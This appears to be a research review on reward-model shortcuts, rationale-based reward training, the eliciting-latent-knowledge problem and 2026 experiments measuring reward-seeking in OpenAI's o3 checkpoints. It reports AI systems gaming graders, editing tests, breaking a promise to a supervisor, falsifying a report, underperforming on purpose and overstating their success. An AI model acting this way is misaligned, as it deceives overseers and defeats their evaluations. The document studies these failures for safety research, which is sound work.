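In the first row, customers were about equally pleased with both assistants until they found out what they had bought, so immediate ratings are a poor guide here.

The outcome of buying a television is easy to judge, because the customer soon finds out whether it has the right resolution. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of cause and effect would need more elaborate simulations. For example, if a chatbot talks someone out of apologizing to a friend, that person may never learn that an apology would have saved the friendship. Return visits don't reliably show whether the advice worked, since participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments were 13% more willing to return to the model that had flattered them.

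## Right verdicts for the wrong reasons: experiments with written rationales

Correct verdicts can mislead a reward model, as mistaken ones do. The model may learn to predict verdicts from a feature that usually accompanies quality, such as length, and its predictions then fail on outputs that have one without the other.

### Counting words instead of checking facts

Suppose an evaluator compares 1,000 pairs of answers and always prefers the more accurate one, which is also the longer one in 900 pairs. A reward model that scores only length predicts 90% of the verdicts. Another model judges accuracy but makes mistakes in 12% of pairs, regardless of length, so it predicts 88%. The length model therefore does better on the usual test, which is the share of verdicts a model predicts correctly.

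| Pairs | Number | Length model correct | Accuracy model correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The more accurate answer is longer | 900 | 900 | 792 |
| The more accurate answer is shorter | 100 | 0 | 88 |
| New pairs, both answers equally long | 1,000 | 500 | 880 |

A policy trained on the length score learns to write long answers. When all answers are the same length, the length model picks the better one no more often than chance, while the accuracy model still picks it 88% of the time.

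Using both cues doesn't solve the problem, because a reward model that fits the verdicts as well as possible will still predict that the evaluator prefers the longer answer whenever the cues conflict. The accuracy check favours the shorter answer in 196 of the original pairs. It is wrong in 108 of them (12% of 900) and right in 88 (88% of 100), so the evaluator prefers the longer answer in 55% of these pairs.

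Collecting 100,000 more pairs of the same kind would not change these percentages. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Selective Tie Learning* that this kind of reliance can persist even with unlimited comparisons, because it comes from how features occur together in the data.

### Robots that passed the test and failed the task

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) produced this failure in three simulated robot tasks. A program with access to the true reward supplied 52,326 comparisons for each task. The reward models predicted held-out comparisons very well, but the policies trained on those models did badly.

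| Task | Reward model's accuracy | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a patient | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In most of the recorded feeding attempts, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. Suppose its position counts as +10 when it is 10 centimetres in front of the mouth and −10 when it is 10 centimetres behind. A reward that increases as this number falls fits the recordings well, but it keeps increasing after the spoon has passed the mouth. The reward model had learned something like this, and the policy moved the spoon towards the patient's head and even behind it.

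In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun. The reward model had correctly ranked a folded arm below a successful reach, but high speed was correlated with slightly higher rewards in the recordings, and the policy could spin the robot far faster than anything recorded. In all three tasks, the reward model scored the failed policy above one trained on the true reward, so poor reinforcement learning did not cause the failures.

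Tien and colleagues greatly improved the reaching robot by hiding irrelevant measurements, such as the speed of its joints, from the reward model. This didn't help with feeding, because the misleading measurement there was the distance between spoon and mouth, which the model needed. Hiding relevant information did harm in another version of the feeding task, where success fell from 97% to 4% when the reward model couldn't observe the food, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food.

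### Length and formatting in language models

Verdicts in real collections favour longer answers much less than those in the invented one, but reward models can magnify a mild preference. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) examined three collections in which always choosing the longer answer matched 56% to 63% of the verdicts. In reward models trained on these collections, the average correlation between an answer's length and its score ranged from 0.55 to 0.72.

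Length had the strongest effect on a policy with WebGPT, a collection of human verdicts on answers to general questions. Reinforcement learning lengthened the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens (words or parts of words). When Singhal and colleagues compared answers of similar length from before and after training, only 2% of the gain in reward remained, compared with 27% and 53% in the other two collections.

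They then replaced the reward model with a formula that scored answers only on how close they came to a target length. On WebGPT, simulated evaluators preferred the resulting answers over those of the original policy 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the learned reward. On a collection of artificial conversations, the figures were 64% and 63%. Any preference for length among the simulated evaluators can't fully explain these results, because choosing the longest of eight answers from the original policy produced longer text than the formula did in both cases, yet won only 48% and 52% of comparisons.

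One remedy for a reward model's preference for length is to remove comparisons until long and short answers win equally often. On WebGPT this eliminated the preference, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On the artificial conversations, most of the preference remained. The remedy worked best on technical questions, where the policy wrote shorter answers and the simulated evaluators liked them more.

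Length can also be a good reason to prefer an answer. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that people often favour detailed explanations and sometimes ask for them. Correcting for length can therefore go too far, and *One Bias After Another* (2026) describes overcorrection in reward models that developers had trained to have no length bias. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an experiment in which two corrections more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where evaluators wanted the longer answer. It also warns that reward models rely on several related cues at once, so suppressing one may redirect training towards the others.

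Formatting is one of those other cues. The RM-Bench test includes easy pairs, in which the better answer has the more elaborate formatting, and hard pairs, in which the worse answer does. *CDRRM* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists results for five reward models that output only a score. Four of them chose the better answer in 82% to 92% of the easy pairs but only 45% to 51% of the hard ones. The model with the highest score on the easy pairs, 91.8%, had the lowest on the hard pairs, 44.8%. Three generative reward models, which write a rationale before their verdict, scored between 56% and 76% on the hard pairs.

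Developers can also add information that ordinary verdicts lack. Moya and colleagues study *ties*, pairs of equally good answers that differ only in surface features, each marked as the winner half the time. If a reward model scores a padded copy 2 points above the original, its average loss on the tie is 1.13. The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, so training closes the gap. But someone first has to decide that padding doesn't matter, since a verdict alone doesn't include that information.

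### Matching a model's reasons with a person's

Evaluators can write down the reasons for their judgments. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Alibaba's Qwen team, used such explanations to check the reasons given by generative reward models. The researchers took comparisons from HelpSteer3, a dataset in which experts had explained their preferences, and had GPT-5 split each explanation into separate points. They discarded vague remarks and kept comparisons with three to seven points.

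The model under test lists five reasons and then gives its verdict. Another language model matches these reasons with the expert's points and rates each match from 0 to 1. Each reason can match only one point, so a broad statement such as "B follows the instructions better" can't count several times. If the matches for comparison $i$ add up to $S_i$ and the expert made $n_i$ points, then over $N$ comparisons

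$$\text{rationale consistency} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{S_i}{n_i}$$

In one example, a user wanted advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 and the message that playing your game in advance relieves stress. The expert preferred answer B, and so did two OpenAI models, o3-mini and o3.

| The expert's point | o3-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| A leaves out the product's name | Missed | Found |
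| A uses hashtags, which don't suit an advertisement | Missed | Missed |
| A exceeds 100 characters | Missed | Found |
| B leaves out the idea of playing in advance | Missed | Found |

The smaller model, o3-mini, praised B's emoji, clear labels and heading, which promised fewer than 100 characters, but gave no sign of having checked the length. Its rationale consistency here was 0 and o3's was 0.75, although both would have received full marks on verdicts alone. The last point in the table is a criticism of B, the winner, so a model that looks only for reasons to praise B will miss it.

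Across 19 models, those with more accurate verdicts generally also had higher rationale consistency, but there were large exceptions. For example, o3-mini's verdicts were about as accurate as o3's, but its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Even the best models reached a rationale consistency of only about 0.4.

Wang and colleagues call correct verdicts with incorrect reasons "deceptive alignment". That term usually means a system behaves well in training so that it can pursue other goals later. Their tests show no such plan, and a shortcut that predicts the verdict is enough to explain the results.

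### Rewarding the verdict and the reasons together

The researchers then trained generative reward models in two ways. One reward was 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The other multiplied this number, $v$, by a score for the reasons:

$$R = v \times \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k} P_k\, m_k$$

Here $m_k$ is 1 if the model's $k$-th reason matches one of the expert's $n$ points and 0 otherwise, and $P_k$ is the share of the first $k$ reasons that match. Suppose the expert made four points and the model's reasons match three. If those three reasons come first on the list, a correct verdict scores 0.75. If two irrelevant reasons come before them, it scores 0.36. A correct verdict with o3-mini's reasons for the advertisement would score 0, the same as a wrong verdict.

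| | Before training | Verdicts only | Verdicts and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale consistency on HelpSteer3 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Rationale consistency on creative writing | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Reasons that praise one answer without comparing it with the other | 18% | 62% | 0.05% |

During training, both methods produced correct verdicts at almost the same rate. But the model trained on verdicts alone gradually replaced specific evidence with general remarks, such as that one answer was more detailed. Finding the exact line where a program fails takes work, and training on verdicts alone gives no extra reward for that work if a general impression leads to the same verdict.

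The difference was clearer on other tests. For the larger of two models, accuracy on RM-Bench was 84.9% after training on verdicts alone and 87.1% after training on verdicts and reasons. On JudgeBench, which requires more knowledge and reasoning, accuracy rose from 75.7% to 82.0%.

Wang and colleagues also trained a policy with each version of this model. On a creative writing test, the policy scored 41.1% before reinforcement learning, 62.0% after training with the verdict-only model and 69.1% after training with the other version. They suggest that creative prompts often contain requirements, such as a word limit, that a reward model has to check. On difficult general prompts, the scores were 12.6%, 19.1% and 21.2%, and the confidence intervals for the last two overlap.

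### Other ways to use reasons

A comparison has only two possible winners, so a judge can often reach the correct verdict by luck. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* found that 20% to 30% of leading models' correct verdicts came with flawed critiques. The figure was 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44% for a small 7-billion-parameter judge. Some critiques contained false statements, while others were true but trivial. In one, the judge criticized a message of sympathy as too sombre but missed that the other message dismissed the reader's feelings.

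To fix this, the researchers gave a correct verdict 1 point, plus a bonus if the main arguments resembled those of a human critique. A lucky guess therefore still earned most of the reward, whereas under the multiplied reward it could earn nothing.

Few datasets contain human critiques, so the researchers trained another model to predict the bonus for comparisons without them. They had to keep updating this model during training because its accuracy declined as the judge's critiques changed, much as a frozen reward model fails on a new policy's outputs. When they gave the bonus only where a human critique existed, the judge did worse than with no bonus.

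The full method averaged 63.4% across seven tests, compared with 61.6% without the bonus. A policy trained with the resulting judge won 52% of comparisons against one trained with a verdict-only judge, lost 39% and tied the rest. Its answers were also shorter, so length doesn't explain the wins.

*RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explicitly separates relevant features from irrelevant ones. Its reward model lists the differences between two answers and labels each one material or immaterial. A false claim is material, while extra length is immaterial unless the user asked for it. The model then turns the material differences into criteria and applies these to both answers to reach a verdict.

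A model that can see both answers while writing criteria may produce criteria that fit its initial preference. Chen and colleagues therefore had a larger model write the criteria for the training examples from the prompt and the list of differences, without the full answers or the human verdict. They then used reinforcement learning, with a reward that multiplied a score for the verdict by a score for the reasons, much like Wang and colleagues' reward.

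| | Accuracy | Reference reasons found | Correct verdicts without matching evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 74.5% | 68.3% | 10.8% |
| Verdicts only | 75.1% | 54.1% | 22.5% |
| Verdicts and reasons | 77.7% | 79.6% | 4.6% |

As in the Qwen study, training on verdicts made the reasons worse while accuracy barely changed. The evidence about human reasons is weaker here because one Qwen model wrote the reference reasons for this test, another wrote the training examples, and the reward model was also a Qwen model. Some of the improvement may come from learning how Qwen models explain a preference.

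Reasons can also be simple labels. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026), people compared 350 pairs of routes taken by a simulated off-road vehicle and ticked reasons such as "safe clearance" or "smoothness". The reward model learned to predict both the preference and the reasons. The researchers compared this method with *regularization*, here a penalty for rewards that are very large or change abruptly. They added the learned reward, at a low or a high weight, to an ordinary reward for reaching the goal. The table gives the results at the high weight.

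| What the reward model learned from | Attempts that reached the goal safely | Approval in blind comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences | 65% | 23% |
| Preferences and reasons | 68% | 67% |
| Preferences with regularization | 82% | 82% |
| Preferences and reasons with regularization | 73% | 80% |

Adding reasons to preferences helped a lot, but adding regularization helped more and required no extra work from the evaluators. At the low weight, the two together had the highest success rate, 78%, compared with 75% for regularization alone. Only three people made the blind comparisons, so small differences mean little. The design may also limit how much reasons can help, because the reward and the predicted reasons are separate outputs of one network. The network could correctly predict "safe clearance" and still base the reward on something else.

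### Reasons stated in advance

Developers can also write down the reasons before anyone sees the answers. A *rubric* lists criteria for one prompt, such as "names the product" and "stays under 100 characters". Written principles apply to many prompts, and they can work well. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, a model that selects the relevant principles before it judges averaged 83.8% on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, just below the 84.6% of their own best model. The two models differ in more than their use of reasons, so the comparison doesn't show which approach is better.

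Whoever writes a rubric has to predict what will matter. In the advertising example, few people would have thought to forbid hashtags before an answer used them. Liu and colleagues therefore derive the criteria from differences between the preferred and the rejected answer, supported by quotations. They trained a model on 3,000 examples to write such rubrics. When following these rubrics, an 8-billion-parameter judge with no further training got 81.1% of the hard RM-Bench pairs right.

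A rubric was kept for training only if it led a language model to the human verdict. This filter removes rubrics that point to the wrong answer, but not ones that point to the right answer for a bad reason. A rubric that rewarded clear labels would have passed this test in the advertising example, since B had the clearer labels.

Liu and colleagues also deleted criteria at random from an existing collection and retrained the judge. Its accuracy, originally 95.65%, never fell by more than 0.42 percentage points. They conclude that many of the criteria were redundant, but the same result would follow if the judge made little use of the criteria and predicted the verdict directly from the answers.

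Rubrics can also encourage length. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a study in which criteria that required something to be present carried 90.2% of the weight. Longer answers tended to satisfy more of these criteria. A policy can meet "mentions the side effects" by adding a sentence, but each added sentence makes "contains no false claims" harder to satisfy.

### Finding the reasons by editing the output

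Most reward models output only a score, without a rationale, but researchers can still change one feature of an output and see whether the score changes. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to propose which feature led a reward model to score one answer above another. Another model then added that feature to the lower-scoring answer and removed it from the higher-scoring one. An explanation passed if adding the feature raised the score and removing it lowered the score.

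The best explainers passed both parts 38% to 48% of the time, and GPT-4o, without special training, passed 35% to 38%, so more than half of these plausible explanations failed. A failure doesn't always show that the explanation was wrong, because an edit can accidentally change other things.

Applied to one reward model, the method identified six possible surface preferences:

- padding
- formal or prestigious wording
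- repeating the user's own details
- adding uses that nobody asked about
- a decisive tone
- precise statements of uncertainty

An answer such as "You can expect around 70% accuracy" might score higher with an added claim of 80–90% confidence, even if that figure has no basis.

He and colleagues then inserted these features into rejected answers and retrained the reward model to keep scoring those answers below the preferred ones. Its score on a test of resistance to such tricks rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. Retraining on the same amount of ordinary comparison data instead raised the score to 76.2%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on knowing the model's reasons.

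A feature that predicts the verdicts in a dataset may not affect a particular model's decisions. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) studied models that decide whether one sentence contradicts another. They found ten surface features that predicted the labels, then edited each one out of the text to test whether the models relied on it. One model relied on nine of the features, while another trained on the same data relied on six. Ravuru and Srivastava also searched reward-model data for such features, but that search can identify only possible shortcuts.

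### Stated reasons and actual causes

A model's rationale can match an expert's without having caused the model's verdict. The model writes its reasons first, but it may already favour an answer and choose reasons to support it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that written reasoning often justifies a biased decision in this way. When they rewarded only the reasons in one experiment, the model began to give verdicts that contradicted its reasons.

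People can also misreport the reasons for their choices. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied its influence when asked. An evaluator might likewise prefer an answer because it is long, then sincerely write that it is more accurate.

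Training on that explanation could still be useful. If the true reward is what the evaluator would endorse on reflection, accuracy is a better guide to it than the length that influenced the choice. Asking for reasons may also make people judge more carefully, as Wang and colleagues note. But a reward model trained this way learns which reasons people consider acceptable, and these may differ from the reasons that produced their verdicts.

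The measurements also depend on language models. Wang and colleagues calculated rationale consistency with two different models as the matcher and got almost identical results. This makes random matching errors an unlikely explanation, but both models could make the same mistake. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* reports a small check against human labels for 49 critiques. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 92% of them correctly when it compared their main arguments with a human critique, but only 73% without one.

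The expert's list may be incomplete too, and a valid reason the expert left out gets no credit. The maximum rationale consistency depends on how often two careful people would give the same reasons, so a score of 0.4 may be closer to the maximum than it looks. For the creative writing test, three people annotated each of 350 examples, and the researchers kept only the 207 without disagreement.

Rewarding reasons during training on HelpSteer3 raised rationale consistency by 0.12 on that dataset but by only 0.014 on creative writing. Training on verdicts alone lowered consistency on creative writing by 0.07, so the main benefit of rewarding reasons outside HelpSteer3 was to prevent that decline.

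### A measurable meaning of "understanding the reasons"

A test of whether a reward model understands the reasons for a verdict has to check more than whether it can write them down. The model's verdict should change when someone changes the features named in the reasons, and stay the same when only irrelevant features change. This should hold even for new kinds of output, where the old surface cues no longer predict quality.

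The two advertisements could be used to test whether a reward model prefers B for the expert's reasons. Suppose someone adds the product's name to A, removes the hashtags and shortens it to fewer than 100 characters, while keeping the idea of playing in advance. A now has none of the faults on the expert's list, and B still has one, so a model that preferred B for those reasons should now prefer A. If someone adds only emoji and clear labels to the original A, the model should still prefer B.

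Researchers could repeat such edits on many pairs and count how often the verdict responds as the stated reasons imply. They could also replace the rationale with one that supports the other answer, to see whether the verdict depends on it. Rationale consistency would still be useful for measuring whether the model finds the reasons that people give. Researchers could test evaluators in the same way. An evaluator who says the hashtags decided the verdict should be less sure of it once the hashtags are removed.

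## Policies that learn to predict their grader: a theoretical problem and the o3 measurements

A policy also benefits from predicting its evaluator's verdicts, because they determine its reward. Christiano designed Arthur, the approval-directed agent, to do this openly. A language model might learn to do it without anyone intending it, and then do good work only where it expects good work to be rewarded. The danger is greatest when the policy knows something that its evaluator doesn't.

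### The guarded diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that operates the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show for each plan the system might carry out. People judge some of these forecast videos, another model learns to predict their judgments, and the system looks for a plan whose video gets a high score from that model.

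This is reward modelling with videos as the outputs. Many of the plans are too complicated for people to follow, so evaluators can judge them only by the video. A plan that swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, or makes the camera show a false image, can score as well as a plan that keeps the diamond safe.

The predictor, however, can forecast the false image correctly only if its calculations somehow include the tampering. Christiano, Cotra and Xu therefore add a *reporter*, which reads those calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People supply the answers in simple cases, and training rewards the reporter for matching them. The researchers hope it will also answer honestly in cases that people can't judge.

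Two different reporters would do well in this training. The *direct translator* looks up where the diamond is according to the predictor and puts that into words. The *human simulator* uses only the plan and the video to predict what a person would conclude from them.

| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator | A person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays on the pedestal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
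| A thief takes it in full view | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it behind a false image | No | Yes | Yes |

As long as people answer correctly, both reporters get the same reward on every training example, and it isn't obvious which one training would produce. Evaluators' mistakes make training favour the human simulator. If people label 1,000 cases and a false image fools them in 10, the simulator matches all 1,000 labels and the direct translator matches 990.

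### Labels from someone who knows the trick

One remedy is to take the labels from a person who knows more than the evaluator. A trusted operator runs the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then records what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of, and the operator exploits number 9. An observer who checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 finds nothing wrong and says the diamond is safe. A reporter that imitates this observer gets the answer wrong, while the direct translator gets it right.

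But training could instead produce a better simulator, one that imitates an observer who checks all 100 weaknesses. This reporter would also detect the operator's trick, so the direct translator would lose its advantage. The two reporters would differ only when the system exploited something no person knows about, such as an obscure way to corrupt a computer's memory through its transistors. The imagined observer would miss the attack, and the simulator would answer that the diamond was safe.

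Christiano, Cotra and Xu extend the argument to people who have AI assistants, including those that recursive reward modelling would supply. Training assistants that can teach people everything the vault's system knows might take far more computation than training the system itself. If the assistants are trained with less computation than that, the reporter could simulate a person who is as well informed as the assistants can make them, and still leave out whatever that person doesn't understand.

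These are worst-case arguments. Christiano, Cotra and Xu reject a remedy if they can describe one plausible situation in which it fails, so their counterexamples don't show that ordinary training produces human simulators. They later invited others to propose remedies. One idea that earned an honourable mention in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* compares two situations with identical videos, one where the diamond is safe and one where a hacked camera hides a theft. A human simulator gives the same answer in both, so it would score lower if training rewarded sensitivity to what really happened.

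### Why ordinary tests can't separate the two policies

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, looked for a similar problem in real language models. Their 2026 paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, defines *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a policy acts on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. The grader can be a reward model during training, a test's scoring program, or a monitor that watches a released model.

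If the developers want honesty and the grader rewards it, a policy that tries to do what the developers want will be honest, and so will a policy that tries to satisfy the grader. More honesty tests won't distinguish the two, because every test has a grader too. Training can't remove the second policy either, since that policy gets full reward whenever it predicts the grader correctly.

A policy's written reasoning occasionally states its motive. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, OpenAI's summary of the work, includes a case where a user asked a version of the company's reasoning model o3 for a random odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and returned 4. But a policy can act on such a belief without writing about it, and long written reasoning often doesn't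 show which thought led to the action.

Researchers could also state the grader's preference in the prompt and see whether the policy follows it, but capable models recognize the set-up. In one transcript, GPT-5.5 concluded that the conflict between the user's and grader's preferences was a test and wrote its code the way the user wanted. In another, a model followed the user's preference because it expected graders to reward that choice, so the test failed to detect that the model was seeking reward.

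### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues instead change the policy's beliefs through training. A language model writes thousands of documents, such as news articles, company style guides and meeting transcripts, set in a world where OpenAI's grader rewards one way of writing code and OpenAI's leadership wants another. They train the policy further on these documents, so that it treats the claims as background knowledge and nothing in the prompt looks suspicious. The documents describe only what each party prefers and never show an AI system acting on those preferences, because the policy could simply copy such behavior.

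Suppose the documents say only that the grader prefers *list comprehensions*, a compact way to build a list in Python, to ordinary loops. If the policy then writes more comprehensions, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like them too. A model in early trials made a similar inference. It had been trained to please OpenAI's leadership, and after learning that EU law favoured comprehensions, it concluded that the leadership must support the law and wrote comprehensions. The final design therefore gives the grader and another party opposite preferences, so the policy can't satisfy both.

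A second copy of the same policy learns the reverse. If $R$ is the share of programs that contain comprehensions, the measure is

$$\text{gap} = R(\text{grader for, users against}) - R(\text{grader against, users for})$$

A policy that has only a general preference for comprehensions uses them equally often in both copies, so its gap is zero. A policy that always follows the grader has a gap of 100 percentage points, and one that always follows users has a gap of −100. Since a rate near 0% or 100% can't move much closer to that limit, the researchers often convert the rates to log-odds, the inverse of the logistic function. On that scale, a rise from 95% to 98% is about as large as a rise from 50% to 73%.

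To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please the leadership. On short programming tasks, the gaps always identified the party each version had been trained to please. On three other tests, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to that version's training, which had worked least well, and to the original model's existing lean towards the grader. This is plausible, but it also means that the method has not yet reliably identified a policy that puts users first.

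### The promise to the supervisor

The researchers then measured four *checkpoints*, versions of o3 saved at different stages of reinforcement learning meant to make it more capable, before any safety training. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, covering three features of coding style and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Across 14 coding tests, the average gap in the grader's favour grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones. Gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, so the policy had not simply become more responsive to authorities in general. On two of the four main tests, though, the increase was small or uncertain for some pairings.

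Coding style is harmless, so a further experiment used honesty instead. The policy needs administrator rights to finish a programming task. To get them, it has to promise a supervisor that it will never use a certain file-editing tool, but it can't finish the task without that tool. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and the leadership demands honesty. In the other copy's documents, these preferences are swapped.

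| | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| A policy that follows the grader | Breaks the promise | Keeps it |
| A policy that follows the leadership | Keeps it | Breaks the promise |
| A policy that always keeps promises | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| Early o3 checkpoint | Broke it in 40% of runs | Broke it in 24% |
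| Late o3 checkpoint | Broke it in 87% of runs | Broke it in 9% |

The late checkpoint behaves almost like the policy that follows the grader. In one run, it recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, reasoned that the grader runs tests that would fail if the model stopped, and then made the promise and broke it. The pattern was similar in a second test, where the model faced penalties unless it falsified a regulatory report.

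The late checkpoint already broke promises about as often before it had seen any of the documents, so that behavior can't be attributed to them. The large change came from learning that the grader rewards honesty. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate of broken promises well below its starting level. Højmark and colleagues suspect that so much text about honesty made the policy more honest regardless of what the grader rewarded. The difference between the two copies is therefore better evidence than either rate alone.

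Training a policy to cheat also increased the measured reward-seeking. Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b with reinforcement learning on programming tasks until it learned to edit the tests instead of solving the problems. In the choice between comprehensions and loops, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points for the original model and 86 for the cheating one. The documents never mention editing tests, so the cheating model seems to have learned something broader than how to edit them. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, the gap rose much less, from 2 points in the original to 15 in the cheating version.

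### Unreleased models, automatic graders and side effects

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) compares the late o3 checkpoint with the released model that people used. In the test with the regulatory report, reasoning about graders or oversight that the scenario didn't mention fell from 54.9% of runs to 2.7%, and misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In a test with an impossible programming task, such reasoning barely fell, from 62.1% to 58.3%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the released model has better motives or has learned not to write down the worse ones. A commenter on *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* argues that safety training has "definitely not completely undone" the tendency.

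The evidence also comes from a single training run, and it bears only indirectly on reward models that learn from people. The grader in the documents scores code automatically, and the cheating models learned from programs that run tests. A policy may find it easier to predict what a test suite will accept than what a person will like. The o3 results don't show how strongly human verdicts alone would produce reward-seeking.

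Another difficulty is that the researchers draw conclusions about the original model from measurements of a retrained copy. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a list that members of the team published soon afterwards, gives an example of how this can go wrong. They trained Kimi K2.5 on documents in which developers erase a model's abilities if it scores too well on a test, to see whether it would fail on purpose. It sometimes did underperform deliberately, but it did so because it believed the developers had already erased its abilities and it was no longer clever enough to do well.

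A more capable policy might also notice that its new beliefs conflict with its other knowledge. Højmark and colleagues searched their transcripts for such doubts and found no clear case. But a future model that became suspicious could hide its preferences, in which case a gap of zero would mean very little. Even now, a low gap on an unfamiliar model might mean only that the documents had not worked, because policies that could answer direct questions about the invented facts often failed to recall them during a task.

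### Habits or a picture of the grader

On one reading, all this is a natural result of training on verdicts. What people want varies from task to task, but satisfying the grader earns reward on every task, so training strengthens any tendency to work out what the grader will approve, with the human simulator as the extreme case.

Alex Turner, an AI researcher whom Højmark and colleagues cite, argued against this picture in 2022. On Turner's account, reward strengthens whatever calculations led to it. A robot rewarded each time it puts rubbish in a bin becomes more likely to notice rubbish, pick it up and carry it to the bin. The robot doesn't need to represent the reward, let alone want it, for this to happen. Training does select for policies that get reward, but it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. Similarly, evolution selected for reproductive success,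 yet people mostly don't treat it as their goal.

The two readings predict different results when only beliefs about the grader change. A fixed habit of finishing tasks, or of keeping promises, would produce about the same behaviour in both copies. The late checkpoint's 87% and 9% are very hard to explain by such a habit, especially since the documents contained no behaviour to imitate. So at least some policies represent a grader and act on their beliefs about it.

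Other work from 2026 supports this. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that during o3's capabilities training, the share of alignment tests in which the policy wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no tasks of that kind. In one test, reasoning about graders and oversight became more common while the total amount of reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning can't fully explain the increase. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5. When researchers weakened that model's internal representation of a grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training, which is more direct evidence than anything a model writes about itself.

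*Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* describes a similar intervention on an open model, Qwen3.6-27B. The researchers compared the model's internal activity when they told it to expect automatic grading and when they told it to expect a human evaluator. Pushing the activity towards the automatic-grading pattern substantially changed how the model behaved in tests of violence, falsehood and cheating.

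There is also good evidence for habits. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that models trained to cheat learned many context-specific tricks and only a slight general drive to use them. Redwood's version of Kimi K2.5 fits this description, since it learned to edit tests while its gap stayed at 15 points. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes: a tirade*, an August 2026 post, gives the everyday example of Anthropic's Claude Opus, which tends to make its work look more successful than it is. The writer could easily get the model to understand that the user dislikes this, but found it nearly impossible to make it stop. The writer calls such tendencies "reward-instilled reflexes", because a policy flexibly pursuing approval would have changed its behaviour.

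One of the researchers behind the o3 measurements objected in the comments that models do adapt to what they think the grader wants. The writer replied that the measurements were interesting and already convincing on that point. They therefore disagree only about how much of a model's ordinary behaviour comes from pursuing approval and how much comes from habits that no longer earn approval. *RL creates split personas* suggests that both may exist in one model, because reinforcement learning doesn't require a consistent character, and a policy may behave one way when it expects a program to grade its work and another way when it expects a different kind of judge.

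Turner's position has changed too. In *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, Turner concedes that language models have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen thoughts about it from the start. But Turner distinguishes finding an unintended way to pass a test from wanting the reward itself, and notes that in an Anthropic experiment Claude altered its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials. If a true reward optimizer had to choose between completing the task and getting the reward, it would reliably choose the reward. The broken promise did not involve that choice, because breaking it also completed the task. The o3 measurements are therefore evidence that the policy represents its grader, but they do not contradict Turner's narrower claim.

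They also don't show why a policy wants the grader's approval. It may value approval for its own sake, or it may want to avoid retraining so that it can pursue another goal later. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* acknowledges that every result so far fits both explanations, and proposes using another pair of opposite beliefs to tell them apart. One copy of the policy would believe that the grader has power over its future, and the other would believe that the grader has none. Only a policy with a further goal should care about the difference.
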